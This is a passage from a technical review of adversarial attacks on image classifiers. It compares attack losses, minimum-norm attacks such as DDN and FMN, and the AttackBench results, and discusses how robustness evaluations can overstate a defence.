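*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training penalties that act on the logits. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between a network's logits for an image and for an adversarial version of it. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two add little computation because they need no adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

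Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained MNIST networks with these penalties and attacked 1,000 digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They varied the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. The table gives the robust accuracy.

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
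|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first column uses the usual settings for PGD on MNIST. To see why these settings gave such high figures, Mosbach and colleagues plotted cross-entropy over random planes through the images. For networks trained with the penalties, the plots could contain many local maxima, where a gradient attack stops climbing. On some images, only a small share of the 10,000 starts led to an error.

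Adversarial logit pairing held up better, but its benefit was small and inconsistent. In the table, it was 1.4 points better than adversarial training alone under the usual settings but 2.3 points worse under the strongest attack. When only half of the training images were adversarial, it was 1.7 points better under the strongest attack. Kannan and colleagues released a network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, whose accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6% when the attack used more steps, larger steps and 100 starts.

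Mosbach and colleagues cut logit squeezing's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 5.0% by making PGD's search more thorough while keeping its cross-entropy loss, so a new loss wasn't necessary. They didn't test whether the margin would have helped. With more than two classes, its peaks can lie in different places from those of cross-entropy, so it might have needed fewer starts. But both losses depend on the same logits, so if the logits are bumpy, both loss surfaces probably are too.

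Another defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately makes the logits discontinuous. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which activations survive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the correct class's lead over the next class along a random direction. The lead jumped between plateaus, even though the largest perturbation changed the input by only 0.1%. This lead is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so switching to the margin would not have given PGD a smooth loss.

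Tramèr and colleagues kept cross-entropy and changed how the attack estimated the slope. At each of 100 steps, they averaged over 20,000 random perturbations of the image. An ordinarily trained network with a claimed robust accuracy of 13.1% fell to 0%, and an adversarially trained one fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. (Their text describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients, which would miss the jumps between plateaus.)

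### When one term of the margin dominates

The margin is a difference between two logits, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_x(z_m - z_y) = \nabla_x z_m + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

The logit margin has one term that raises the logit of the leading wrong class and another that lowers the logit of the correct class. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) study networks on which the gradients of these terms conflict and the larger gradient leads the attack away from a misclassification.

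Take two classes and two pixels, each of which the attacker may change by up to 0.1. With $a$ and $b$ as the changes, let the logits be

$$z_y = 2 - h(a) + 5b, \qquad z_m = -20a + 15b$$

where $h(a) = 50a$ as long as $a$ is between −0.01 and 0.01. Outside that range, $h$ stays at −0.5 or 0.5. At the original image the two terms are

$$\nabla z_m = (-20,\ 15), \qquad \nabla(-z_y) = (50,\ -5)$$

and their sum is (30, 10). PGD therefore raises both pixels. But once $a$ passes 0.01, the correct class's logit stops falling, and the gradient for the first pixel becomes −20. With small steps, the attack moves back and forth around $a = 0.01$ and ends near (0.01, 0.1). The correct class has a logit of 2.0 there and its rival has 1.3, so the answer is still correct.

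An attack that follows only $z_m$ lowers the first pixel and raises the second. At (−0.1, 0.1), the correct class has a logit of 3.0 and the other class has 3.5, so the model misclassifies the input. Both logits rose, but the other class's rose faster. Using cross-entropy does not help PGD here because, with two classes, the cross-entropy gradient has the same signs as the margin gradient.

The sum (30, 10) is a correct gradient, and the margin at first rises fastest in that direction, but the larger term soon disappears. If both logits were linear, it would be right to follow the larger term, so an imbalance between the terms is harmful only when the logits are also nonlinear.

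Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance with a ratio. They take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs, add up the magnitude of the margin's gradient over the pixels that each term dominates, and divide the larger total by the smaller. In the example, the ratio is 30/10 = 3. A high ratio is a sign that an attack may have overestimated robustness, but it is a poor predictor of by how much, partly because the ratio can change during the attack.

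The margin decomposition attack runs 100 steps of PGD from each random start. For the first 20 steps it maximises only one term of the margin, alternating between $z_m$ and $-z_y$ from one start to the next, and for the other 80 it maximises the full margin. In each stage the step size begins at $2\varepsilon$ and shrinks towards zero.

On six of 17 CIFAR-10 defences tested with an L∞ budget of 8/255, margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. The table shows the four defences with the largest imbalances.

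| Defence | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the margin | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

The two ordinary PGD attacks agree to within 0.3 points, but both are wrong by about 25 to 37 points, so a researcher who checked a cross-entropy result by switching to the margin would have gained false confidence in it.

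Unlike with logit squeezing, extra starts didn't fix this. On three of these networks, 100 starts of 400 steps lowered the accuracy under PGD by only 2 to 5 points. The networks also passed the usual checks for hidden gradients. For example, many small steps beat one large step, and an attack with an unlimited budget always succeeded.

Margin decomposition differs from the PGD runs in the table in step size as well as loss, since those runs used fixed steps of a tenth of $\varepsilon$. Large steps can help by themselves. In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.2 on the ordinary margin lead first to (0.1, 0.1) and then to the error at (−0.1, 0.1). Two other experiments show that the loss matters too. Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with the same step size for each loss, and using only the leading wrong class's logit worked better than using the full margin on all four networks. They also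 used their two-stage loss in SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from loss values without computing gradients, and its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points on the three networks tested.

Label smoothing is one likely cause of the imbalance. It replaces a label of 1 for the correct class with a lower value and shares the rest among the wrong classes. This pushes a network to give all the wrong classes similar logits. Ma and colleagues argue that it also shrinks those logits' gradients. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was a measurement error, because accuracy under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%.

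Attacking each wrong class in turn, a method from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), didn't reliably fix the margin's failures. With the margin, it left accuracy at 66.30% on the adversarial interpolation network, compared with 37.53% for targeted DLR and 37.54% for a targeted version of margin decomposition. Targeted DLR runs in APGD, which also starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, so the step size may again explain part of the difference.

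Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own. The new ensemble lowered accuracy at most 0.4 points further than AutoAttack did, and it was slightly weaker on two networks. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a serious problem for a single PGD attack but a small one for AutoAttack.

### Jitter and the Minimal Difference loss

Two later losses address the choice of wrong class. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that untargeted attacks turn most images into only a few of the possible wrong classes. Cats become dogs, for instance, and cars become trucks. Their Jitter loss adds noise to make the attack try other classes:

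$$L = \big\|\hat z + n - Y\big\|_2, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $n$ is fresh random noise at each step. Dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit removes their scale, and $\alpha = 10$ sets their range so that the softmax neither saturates nor becomes almost uniform.

The gradient of $L$ with respect to $\hat z$ is proportional to $\hat z + n - Y$, so the noise changes each class's weight. If the rescaled probabilities are (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and class 1 is correct, the weights without noise are (−0.10, 0.06, 0.04). Noise of (0.02, −0.05, 0.08) changes them to (−0.08, 0.01, 0.12), so this step favours class 3 instead of class 2. Noise on the wrong classes would not affect cross-entropy, which depends only on the correct class's probability. Once an image is misclassified,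 Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which makes the perturbation shrink.

Schwinn and colleagues ran untargeted APGD for 100 steps on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The Jitter loss gave the lowest accuracy on all 19. Among the three older losses, the logit margin was best on 12 networks, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. Accuracy under Jitter was 13.8 points lower than under the best older loss on a network by Jin and Rinard, but only about 0.65 points lower on average on the other 18.

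Most of the attack's improvement on Jin and Rinard's network, whose logits are all close to zero, came from the rescaling. Accuracy was 52.34% under plain cross-entropy and 18.29% under rescaled cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%.

The comparison somewhat favours Jitter, because Schwinn and colleagues chose its noise level for each network from five values, using 100 images, and tuned nothing for the other losses. But computing time alone doesn't explain Jitter's advantage, since DLR with ten times as many steps in total still left every network more accurate than the short Jitter run did.

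Untargeted Jitter doesn't replace targeted attacks, though. With 1,000 steps in total, it left 43.62% accuracy on a network trained with the method from *MMA Training*, while Ma and colleagues report 41.51% under AutoAttack for a network trained the same way.

The Minimal Difference loss makes the attack push down several classes at once. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, designed it for targeted attacks after watching the Carlini-Wagner loss fail. In one of their examples, the attack aimed for class 7 while classes 8 and 9 took turns in the lead. Each step pushed down whichever class led and let the other one rise, so class 7 never won. Their loss for a target $t$ is

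$$L = \sum_i \max(z_i + \delta - z_t,\ 0)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that breaks ties. Every class ahead of the target contributes to the loss, and classes behind it contribute nothing. If the target has a logit of 5 and its rivals have 6.0, 5.9 and 2, the Carlini-Wagner loss lowers only the first rival relative to the target, while the Minimal Difference loss lowers the first two. When only one class is ahead of the target, the two losses have the same gradient.

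Lin and colleagues compared the Minimal Difference loss with cross-entropy, DLR and the Carlini-Wagner loss inside APGD, with 100 steps per run, on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. The Minimal Difference loss found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples in relative terms, depending on the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, it found 0.6% to 4.5% more than the best older loss, which is fewer than 300 extra images in 10,000. The largest gains were on ImageNet, where a randomly chosen target can have many more classes ahead of it.

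Every loss was tested with the same optimiser and number of steps, which is good evidence that the loss caused the improvement. It doesn't show whether the Minimal Difference loss is better than Jitter, because Lin and colleagues measured how often attacks reached a chosen class, while Schwinn and colleagues counted any error. The losses also address different problems, since Jitter uses randomness to escape a poor choice of class, while the Minimal Difference loss keeps the chosen class and handles the competing classes together.

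### Fitting the objective to the defence

All these losses assume that an attack succeeds when the wrong class has the largest logit. Some defences add a detector that rejects inputs that look adversarial, so the attacker also has to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they attacked, using objectives built for each one. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

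One of these defences trains a second network to label images as natural or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", which has the highest score whenever the second network labels the image adversarial. An image that the merged classifier assigns to an ordinary target class therefore fools both networks. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the merged classifier, and it always succeeded.

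Carlini and Wagner designed the merged scores to change almost linearly, as logits do, so that one trade-off constant $c$ would work throughout the search. They report that the most obvious objective often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem three years later in stronger evaluations. They chose 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all had been tested with adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks constructed after the defence is fully specified. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the claimed robustness of all 13 using known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack made for an earlier defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated".

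The detector in The Odds are Odd can catch an attack even if its search on the margin is perfect. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. Suppose a natural image has a lead of 5 that falls to 4.8 with noise, a change of 0.2. An attack with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at 0 stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. If noise then puts the original class ahead by 3, the change is 3.1. PGD instead keeps raising the wrong class, so its lead might be 20 and fall to 14, a change of 6. The detector can reject both attacks because their leads change much more than the natural image's.

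Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimised $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$, so that the altered image would have the same logits as the natural one. The defence was reported to detect 71.4% of attacks, but it detected only 17% of these with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the objective over the noise, it detected none. They expect this attack to work less well if the detector protects an adversarially trained network, because matching another image's logits is harder there, so an attacker may need a different objective for that defence.

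Sometimes the attacker has to change the network instead of the loss. Another of the 13 defences passes its scores through $\log(\exp(y))$, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but makes the computed gradients unstable. The margin of the final scores depends on the same step, so using it as the loss leaves the gradients unstable, but removing the step broke the defence.

### The case for a standard set

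Adaptive attacks are imperfect evidence because the people who propose a defence usually choose the attack and its settings. These people can settle for a weak attack without meaning to, as with the usual PGD settings on logit squeezing. An attack with a fixed procedure makes this harder and lets readers compare defences tested by different groups. AutoAttack, for example, has no settings that the user must tune for each network.

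A poorly tuned attack can only overstate a network's robustness, so it is sensible to run the standard set of attacks first and then try to lower the robustness estimate with an adaptive attack. Tuning Jitter's noise for each network is legitimate for this purpose, though it makes the losses harder to compare.

Running several attacks also succeeds on more images than running only the best one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the most successful attack on each image, and AutoAttack does this. On one CIFAR-10 network, Lin and colleagues found that cross-entropy succeeded on an average of 243 images in 10,000 where the Carlini-Wagner loss failed. The Carlini-Wagner loss succeeded on 76 where cross-entropy failed, so using cross-entropy alone would have missed them.

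A standard set of attacks can still miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find. AutoAttack searches only for classification errors, so a detector may still catch the images it produces. Yu and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard, but they cite evidence that evaluations using existing attacks still overestimate the robustness of defences that combine several networks.

Recent work hasn't settled on a single best loss. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a small group that includes APGD consistently did best. It ranked complete attacks, which differ in their optimisers and norms as well as their losses. It also found that results for the same attack varied between libraries, often because the implementations used different losses or numbers of restarts. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026)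 still uses AutoAttack, and so both cross-entropy and DLR, to evaluate the new defence it proposes. Neither paper tests Jitter, margin decomposition and the Minimal Difference loss with the same optimiser on the same defences, which would be needed to show that any one of them is better than the others.

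## Comparing smallest-perturbation results with fixed-budget results

Carlini and Wagner's attacks give a distance for each image, while PGD and AutoAttack give a robust accuracy at one budget ε. A reader comparing two papers often finds a distance in one and a robust accuracy in the other.

Distances convert easily into robust accuracy. Let $d_i$ be the distance of the closest adversarial example that an attack found for image $i$. Set it to 0 if the network already misclassifies the image and to infinity if the attack failed. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of the $N$ images whose distance is greater than ε:

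$$\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}\big|$$

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, because the same list of distances works for every ε. For this reason, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues prefer minimum-norm attacks in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021).

A fixed-budget run gives one point on the curve. If the attack succeeds on an image at 4/255, the same adversarial example also counts at 8/255, but a failure at 4/255 doesn't show whether the attack would succeed at 8/255. To get distances from such an attack, Cinà and colleagues run it ten times with different budgets. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one success and one failure, then bisect between those two budgets.

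If both searches were perfect and the fixed-budget attack maximised the logit margin, the two methods would agree at every ε, because an error exists within the budget exactly when the smallest distance to an error is no greater than ε. When real attacks disagree at the same ε, the lower robust accuracy is the better estimate.

A distance in one norm can't be converted exactly into a distance in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation with an L∞ distance of 8/255 can have an L2 distance between 0.03 and 1.74.

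### An example with five images

Suppose two minimum-norm attacks each find an adversarial example for all five images in a test. The distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 for attack A, and 0.6 for every image for attack B. The last column gives the smaller distance for each image.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Median distance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
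| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

B has the smaller mean distance, but at ε = 0.5 A breaks four images and B breaks none. The mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so it depends on robust accuracy at every budget up to the largest distance. A failed to find a close example for one image, which adds a long tail to its curve between 0.2 and 3.0 and contributes 0.56 to A's mean of 0.76. The median is the budget at which an attack breaks half the images, so the tail doesn't affect it.

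Neither attack is stronger at every budget. The combined column gives the best estimate of the network's robustness, but a reader can calculate it only from the individual distances, not from the two means or the two medians.

Something similar happened in Rony's untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. DeepFool had a lower median L2 distance than Rony's own attack, DDN, with 1,000 steps (0.266 compared with 0.319), but a higher mean (0.380 compared with 0.362). DeepFool's mean excludes the 1.5% of images on which it failed.

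### What makes published distances hard to compare

Rony's results for targeted attacks on MNIST show that a mean distance over successes can be misleading. Against the hardest target class for each image, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with 100 iterations and a single value of $c$ had a mean distance of 2.606, but it reached the target on only 31.7% of the images. DDN with 100 iterations had nearly the same mean, 2.601, and reached the target on every image.

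A median can include failed attacks if the paper assigns them a distance. Pintor and colleagues use infinity, and Rony uses the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. Both choices give the same median if fewer than half the attacks fail and the distance to the grey image is larger than the median, but they would give very different means.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises the squared distance, and their test of seven objectives probably reports squared distances without labelling them. A reader can't recover the mean distance by taking the square root of the mean squared distance. In the five-image example, A's mean squared distance is 1.83, which has a square root of 1.35, but A's mean distance is 0.76.

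The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the pixel scale. An L2 distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one ImageNet experiment, Pintor and colleagues set the L∞ budget to 0.0004 on the scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the smallest change an image file can store. Rony rounds DDN's images to whole brightness levels but mentions no rounding for DeepFool, which could explain part of DeepFool's smaller median on ImageNet.

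The choice of target can matter more than the choice of attack. On the same MNIST network, the full version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had a mean distance of 1.40 without a target, 1.95 over all targets, and 2.54 for the hardest target. The word "targeted" is also ambiguous, because APGD on targeted DLR and the targeted version of FAB aim at several classes in turn but keep any error they find. Their results belong with those of untargeted attacks.

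Computing time also varies. Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each when they tested objectives. One library's default for the L2 attack is 5 search steps of 1,000 iterations each, a fortieth of the total iterations.

Two papers show how much this might matter. Rony and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues both ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. With 9 search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, Rony and colleagues found a median distance of 2.11. Pintor and colleagues allowed 250 iterations per search step and found 4.22, even though they chose the best settings for each image. The papers used different implementations and may have used different images, so the number of iterations may not be the only cause. But DDN looks about 10% better than Carlini and Wagner's attack on this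 network in Rony's paper, and better by a factor of 2.5 in Pintor's.

### Finding small perturbations without a search for c

Carlini and Wagner's attack is slow mainly because the best value of $c$ differs so much between images. On MNIST, Rony found that it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Three later attacks remove $c$ and control the size of the perturbation directly.

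DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, keeps a current length ε for the perturbation and adjusts it as it goes. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy, rescale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is adversarial, and by 1.05 if it isn't.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to their valid range.

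DDN returns the closest adversarial image it has found. Suppose the direction has settled and the boundary lies 0.9 away along it. DDN starts with a length of 1 and shortens it to 0.95 and then 0.9025, both of which cause an error. The next length, 0.857, is too short, so DDN increases it to 0.9002, which works. A step down and a step up together multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the attack makes finer adjustments as it crosses the boundary back and forth.

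Rony et al. compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which ran 9 search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each. The table gives mean distances for untargeted attacks. Both attacks succeeded on every image, except that DDN with 100 steps failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner | Gradients it computed per image | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
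| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

The 1,000 ImageNet images took Carlini and Wagner's attack more than 35 hours and DDN with 100 steps under ten minutes.

DDN uses the training loss, yet it found smaller perturbations than the logit-gap attack on two of the three datasets. This shows that a minimum-norm attack can work without a logit gap on ordinary networks, but not that cross-entropy is the better loss, because the optimisers also differ. Cross-entropy's changing gradient causes problems in a penalty method, which DDN avoids because it has no distance term and uses only the gradient's direction. It would still fail if saturation rounded the gradient to zero.

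FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, treats the network as linear near the current image to estimate where the decision boundary is, then moves along the boundary towards the point closest to the original image. This requires gradients for all the classes, so Pintor and colleagues expect FAB to scale badly to problems with many classes.

Pintor and colleagues' own attack, FMN (fast minimum-norm), extends DDN's idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. It replaces cross-entropy with a logit gap, because saturation affects a logit gap less. Until it finds an adversarial image, it estimates how far away the boundary is by dividing the correct class's lead by the size of the gradient:

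$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

For the two-pixel classifier with logits (10, 2, 0), this gives the L2 distance of 0.194 calculated earlier. For L∞, FMN would divide the lead of 8 by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient, 40 + 10, and estimate 0.16. After FMN finds an adversarial image, it raises and lowers ε in small steps as DDN does, but the steps shrink over time.

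FMN also shrinks the perturbation only when its size exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε. Under L0, FMN does this by keeping the ε pixel values that have changed most and restoring the others. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling would stop the attack from exploring nearby perturbations under norms that favour few changes.

Each attack had a budget of about 1,000 forward passes per run on a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues. The table gives median L2 distances.

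| Attack | Best settings for each image | One setting for all images |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Much of the deficit of Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore came from its sensitivity to settings. The figures in the middle column required far more than 1,000 passes, since Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image and kept the best result.

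The FMN paper also compares FMN with PGD on ImageNet at fixed budgets. On a ResNet-18 with an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. FMN matched or beat PGD on both networks and in all three norms tested, so a minimum-norm attack can match a fixed-budget attack even at a single ε. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because FMN also adapts its budget and shrinks its steps.

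### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, the source of the 102-attack comparison mentioned earlier, to test attacks under equal conditions. The 102 are implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted in effect, and only some of them ran on ImageNet. Each attack may use a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark counts the passes itself and returns only zero gradients once an attack has used them up. It also saves the closest adversarial image that the attack has produced at any point, because some implementations return only their last one.

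Attacks are then ranked by a score called optimality. As *Evaluating the Evaluators* explains, the area under the curve of robust accuracy isn't comparable between networks, because it depends on their accuracy before the attack. Optimality corrects for this by comparing each attack with the best distance $d_i^*$ that any attack found for each image. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest of these best distances, the definition is equivalent to

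$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - \min(d_i, \varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*\big)}$$

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks.

In the five-image example, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.6. Attack A scores 1.6/1.6, or 100%, and attack B scores 0%, the reverse of their ranking by mean distance. A scores 100% despite missing a much closer example for the fifth image, because any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counts as $\varepsilon_0$. It would score the same if it had failed on that image. This contradicts Cinà and colleagues' statement that only an attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation can score 100%.

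A single hard image can also raise all the scores. If both attacks needed a distance of 30 for the fifth image, B would score 98.7%, even though its perturbations for the other four would still be three times as long as A's. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that the distances are within 2% of the best.

On CIFAR-10, the best L2 attacks were DDN and APGD, both with 92.9%, and FMN was two points behind. Under L∞, APGD on targeted DLR led with 97.6%. APGD works within a fixed budget, so its scores here come from the repeated search over ε. The original APGD and DDN use cross-entropy and FMN uses a logit gap, so the L2 ranking doesn't show an advantage for either kind of loss. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its raw length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

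Under L0, σ-zero, a newer attack built for that norm, ranked first with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%, so an attack designed for one norm can still have a large advantage over a general one. Some of the benchmark's authors also designed σ-zero, FMN or DDN, but the benchmark's code is public, so others can check the ranking.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack did not reach the top five, and its score depended heavily on the library. The table shows the optimality of five implementations on the CIFAR-10 networks, with DDN from Foolbox for comparison. The averages for Carlini and Wagner's attack are calculated from its scores on the five networks.

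| Implementation | No defence | Certified defence | Training against unseen attacks | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.2% | 61.2% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
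| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 69.3% | 84.4% | 64.8% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |

On the network trained against unseen attacks, CleverHans scored 95.2% and TorchAttacks 44.8%, although both had a 100% success rate, finding an adversarial example for every image. The TorchAttacks version used only about 230 of the 1,000 available steps.

The table understates what the original attack can do. Most implementations run about 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, so Cinà and colleagues shortened them to fit AttackBench's limit. In Rony's tests, the attack used between 21 and 54 times as many gradients as that limit allows. The best implementations still came within a few points of DDN on undefended and adversarially trained networks.

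The L∞ version did much worse and was among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the network trained to resist unseen attacks, AdvLib's version found an adversarial example for every image, but its optimality was 0.6%. Almost all of the examples were too far from the original images to be useful for estimating robustness.

### The same attack in two libraries

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these differences to the code. ART's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack computes the gradients of the two logits separately and then subtracts them. This gives the same gradient as differentiating the gap directly, but it takes two backward passes instead of one, so the attack gets fewer steps.

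APGD's score for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with ART's. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code uses one. The extra starts, which normally make an attack stronger, used up the passes before the search had tried small perturbation budgets.

The result most relevant to the choice of loss is harder to interpret. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under L2 and 97% under L∞, while the original code scored only 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues observe that AdvLib uses DLR by default and the original uses cross-entropy. But the two implementations scored about the same on CIFAR-10, with 95.7% and 96.0% under L2 on the network trained with extra data. Croce and Hein had also found only marginal differences between the losses under L2. The gap on ImageNet therefore probably has another cause as well.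 Running one implementation with both losses would show how much of the gap is due to the loss.

Some of the benchmark's lower scores should also be treated with caution. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and computed no gradients, so it can't have changed any image. It should score zero by definition, but its published score is 66.2%.

### When the example has to fool another network

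Perturbation size is the wrong measure of an attack's strength when examples made on one network have to fool another. An example just past the first network's boundary often fails to fool the second, which is why Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ in their transfer test. An attack can therefore do very well in AttackBench and still produce examples that transfer poorly.

Targeted transfer is harder, because the second network has to make the same mistake as the first. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work had overestimated this difficulty by stopping attacks after a few iterations. With enough iterations, even the repeated fast gradient sign method transferred well when combined with simple techniques for improving transfer. Replacing cross-entropy with a plain logit loss improved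 the results by a very large margin. This loss is just the target's logit with its sign reversed:

$$L = -z_t$$

The logit loss is the negative of the target class's logit, so unlike Carlini and Wagner's loss, it ignores the other classes. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) attributes the logit loss's success to its constant gradient. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is always −1, so it doesn't vanish as the gradient of cross-entropy does.

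*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) compared these two losses and Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed for targeted transfer. It generated examples on a ResNet-50 and tested whether they fooled a VGG-16. With cross-entropy and Po+Trip, the target's lead on the ResNet-50 rose quickly in the first few iterations. With the logit loss it kept rising, and the examples transferred much better. The logit loss also raised the logits of other classes substantially, as expected, since it doesn't penalize them.

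The constant gradient can't fully explain the results of an attack that uses signed steps, because those steps ignore the gradient's length. Rounding in the softmax could also matter, and so could the gradient's direction, since the logit loss doesn't push rival classes down.

As with defensive distillation, removing the softmax may be unnecessary. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* describes earlier methods that rescale the logits and then use cross-entropy, and reports that its own rescaling method transfers better than the plain logit loss.

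### How researchers report robustness now

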